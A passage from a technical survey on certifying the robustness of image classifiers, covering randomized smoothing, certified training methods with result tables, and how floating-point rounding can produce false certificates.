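The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so if a company certifies that version but deploys f alone, its customers have no guarantee. The radius depends on how accurately f classifies noisy inputs. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply when f is trained on images without noise, while training with noise can lower accuracy on clean images.

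Converting an l2 radius to l-infinity divides it by √n, as before, so a radius of 1.16 becomes:

- 0.041 for 784-pixel digits;
- 0.021, or about 5/255, for CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072;
- 0.003, or less than 1/255, for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

Lin and colleagues propose reducing the computation by replacing most of the sampling with a calculation. They approximate the network's response to noise by a linear function and draw samples from a simple distribution over the class probabilities instead of running the network again. Their method was up to 494 times faster on two small devices, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an NVIDIA Jetson. Their confidence bound accounts for the random samples, but unlike the guarantee from ordinary smoothing, theirs also depends on how closely these approximations match the real network.

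### Training networks that verifiers can certify

Networks that resist attacks well are often nearly impossible to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The network reached 78.2% accuracy on clean images and 41.6% under AutoAttack. Branch-and-bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified none of the first 500 test images. The robust error is therefore at least 58.4%, but the verifier gives no upper bound below 100%.

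Certified training builds verification into the training objective. The simplest version computes interval bounds during training and penalises the worst score they allow, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow. Surprisingly, intervals work better for this than tighter relaxations do. De Palma attributes this to the interval objective being relatively smooth and therefore easier to optimise. But training on intervals alone lowers accuracy a lot, because it penalises the network for bad scores that no real perturbation can produce.

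Recent methods therefore mix an attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, with interval bounds, which overestimate it. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an attack-trained "teacher" network. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), uses a teacher too, but trains the new network to match its output probabilities. On an attacked image, the new network learns to give the probabilities that the teacher gives on the clean image.

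The table shows the results for l-infinity perturbations. All the networks have seven layers, most of them convolutional. Melis and colleagues certified theirs with α,β-CROWN, and De Palma used OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier. The attacks come from AutoAttack. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Data and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Range for robust error |
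|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 31.6–34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 29.4–35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 63.3–64.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 63.6–65.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 68.9–71.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% | 67.7–72.4% |

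For these networks, the two bounds on test-set robust error are within a few percentage points of each other. For AD-CERT at 8/255, they are less than one point apart.

AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy in all three settings, but the two methods' ranges for robust error overlap each time, so either method's networks could be more robust. AD-CERT's lead is also small at 8/255, where the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist's certified accuracy extends half a percentage point either way.

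The ranges can sometimes show which of two networks is more robust. Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255 for SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its units sort their inputs, which never increases the l-infinity distance between two points. SortNet's robust error is therefore at most 59.6%, while AD-CERT's is at least 63.3%, so SortNet is more robust on this test. At the smaller radius of 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.9%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at 8/255.

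Mixing in attacks also helps much less at a radius of 8/255. At 2/255, interval training alone certifies 56.0% and AD-CERT certifies 65.1%, but at 8/255 they certify 35.3% and 35.8%.

All of these networks are far less accurate than the best uncertified ones. The top network on RobustBench has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255, so it may well be much more robust than SortNet. But attack results alone can't prove this, since they are compatible with any robust error from 26.3% to 100%.

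### When rounding breaks a proof

Rounding can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, and the computer rounds anything in between. Consider a classifier that adds 1,000,000 to x, subtracts 1,000,000, subtracts 0.02, and takes the sign. In exact arithmetic, the score is x - 0.02. The point 0.04, with label +1, then has a margin of 0.02, so it is robust at delta = 0.015.

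In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1,000,000 to 0.04 gives 1,000,000.0625, and the final score is 0.0425. Adding it to 0.03 gives exactly 1,000,000, and the final score is -0.02. The label changes between inputs 0.01 apart, although the proof over the real numbers is correct. The score also has no Lipschitz constant in this arithmetic, because it jumps by 0.0625 between neighbouring inputs.

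Murray tested whether false certificates occur in practice, using an earlier certifier that he and his colleagues had formally proved correct for real arithmetic. On three ordinary networks, he found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At normal radii, a search around the certified test images found none.

He then planted a weakness like the one in the example by adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelling it in the next layer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an l2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. Anyone who supplies a network can therefore make it pass a real-number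 check that it should fail.

Murray's remedy requires the score gap to exceed delta times the Lipschitz constant plus a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. This rounding bound comes from the standard error analysis of computer arithmetic, which limits the relative error of each operation. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic as well shows the actual size of some of these errors, which tightens the bound. The table gives the share of test images with a certified correct label.

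| Data and l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Real arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | 32-bit, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It reduces the number of certified images only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. The rounding allowance grows with the size of the inputs, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the radius, so the allowance takes up more of the score gap. In 64-bit arithmetic the allowance doesn't reduce the number of certified images, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies none. Murray had a computer check the mathematical theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

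Rounding inside the verifier can cause false certificates too. One remedy is exact arithmetic with fractions, but this took tens of hours to compute the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version of Gram iteration, which tracks its own rounding errors, took 20 seconds. Another remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly on a graphics processor, accounts for both the network's rounding and its own, but its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of Murray's five image networks.

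Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout, so the AD-CERT certificates are proofs about an idealised version of each network. His tests suggest that the difference rarely matters at normal radii when nobody has tampered with the weights, but the networks he tested were small and had Lipschitz-based certificates.

As a remedy, Manino and colleagues tested verifying the program that runs the network in 2025. This approach can also account for details that the usual network file formats leave out, such as the order in which the program adds numbers. The order matters because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c), and fast implementations often rearrange sums. But the software verifiers gave few correct verdicts and could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for functions such as tanh made no visible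 difference. The largest network in the benchmark had 170,000 parameters, fewer than the smallest one Murray certified.
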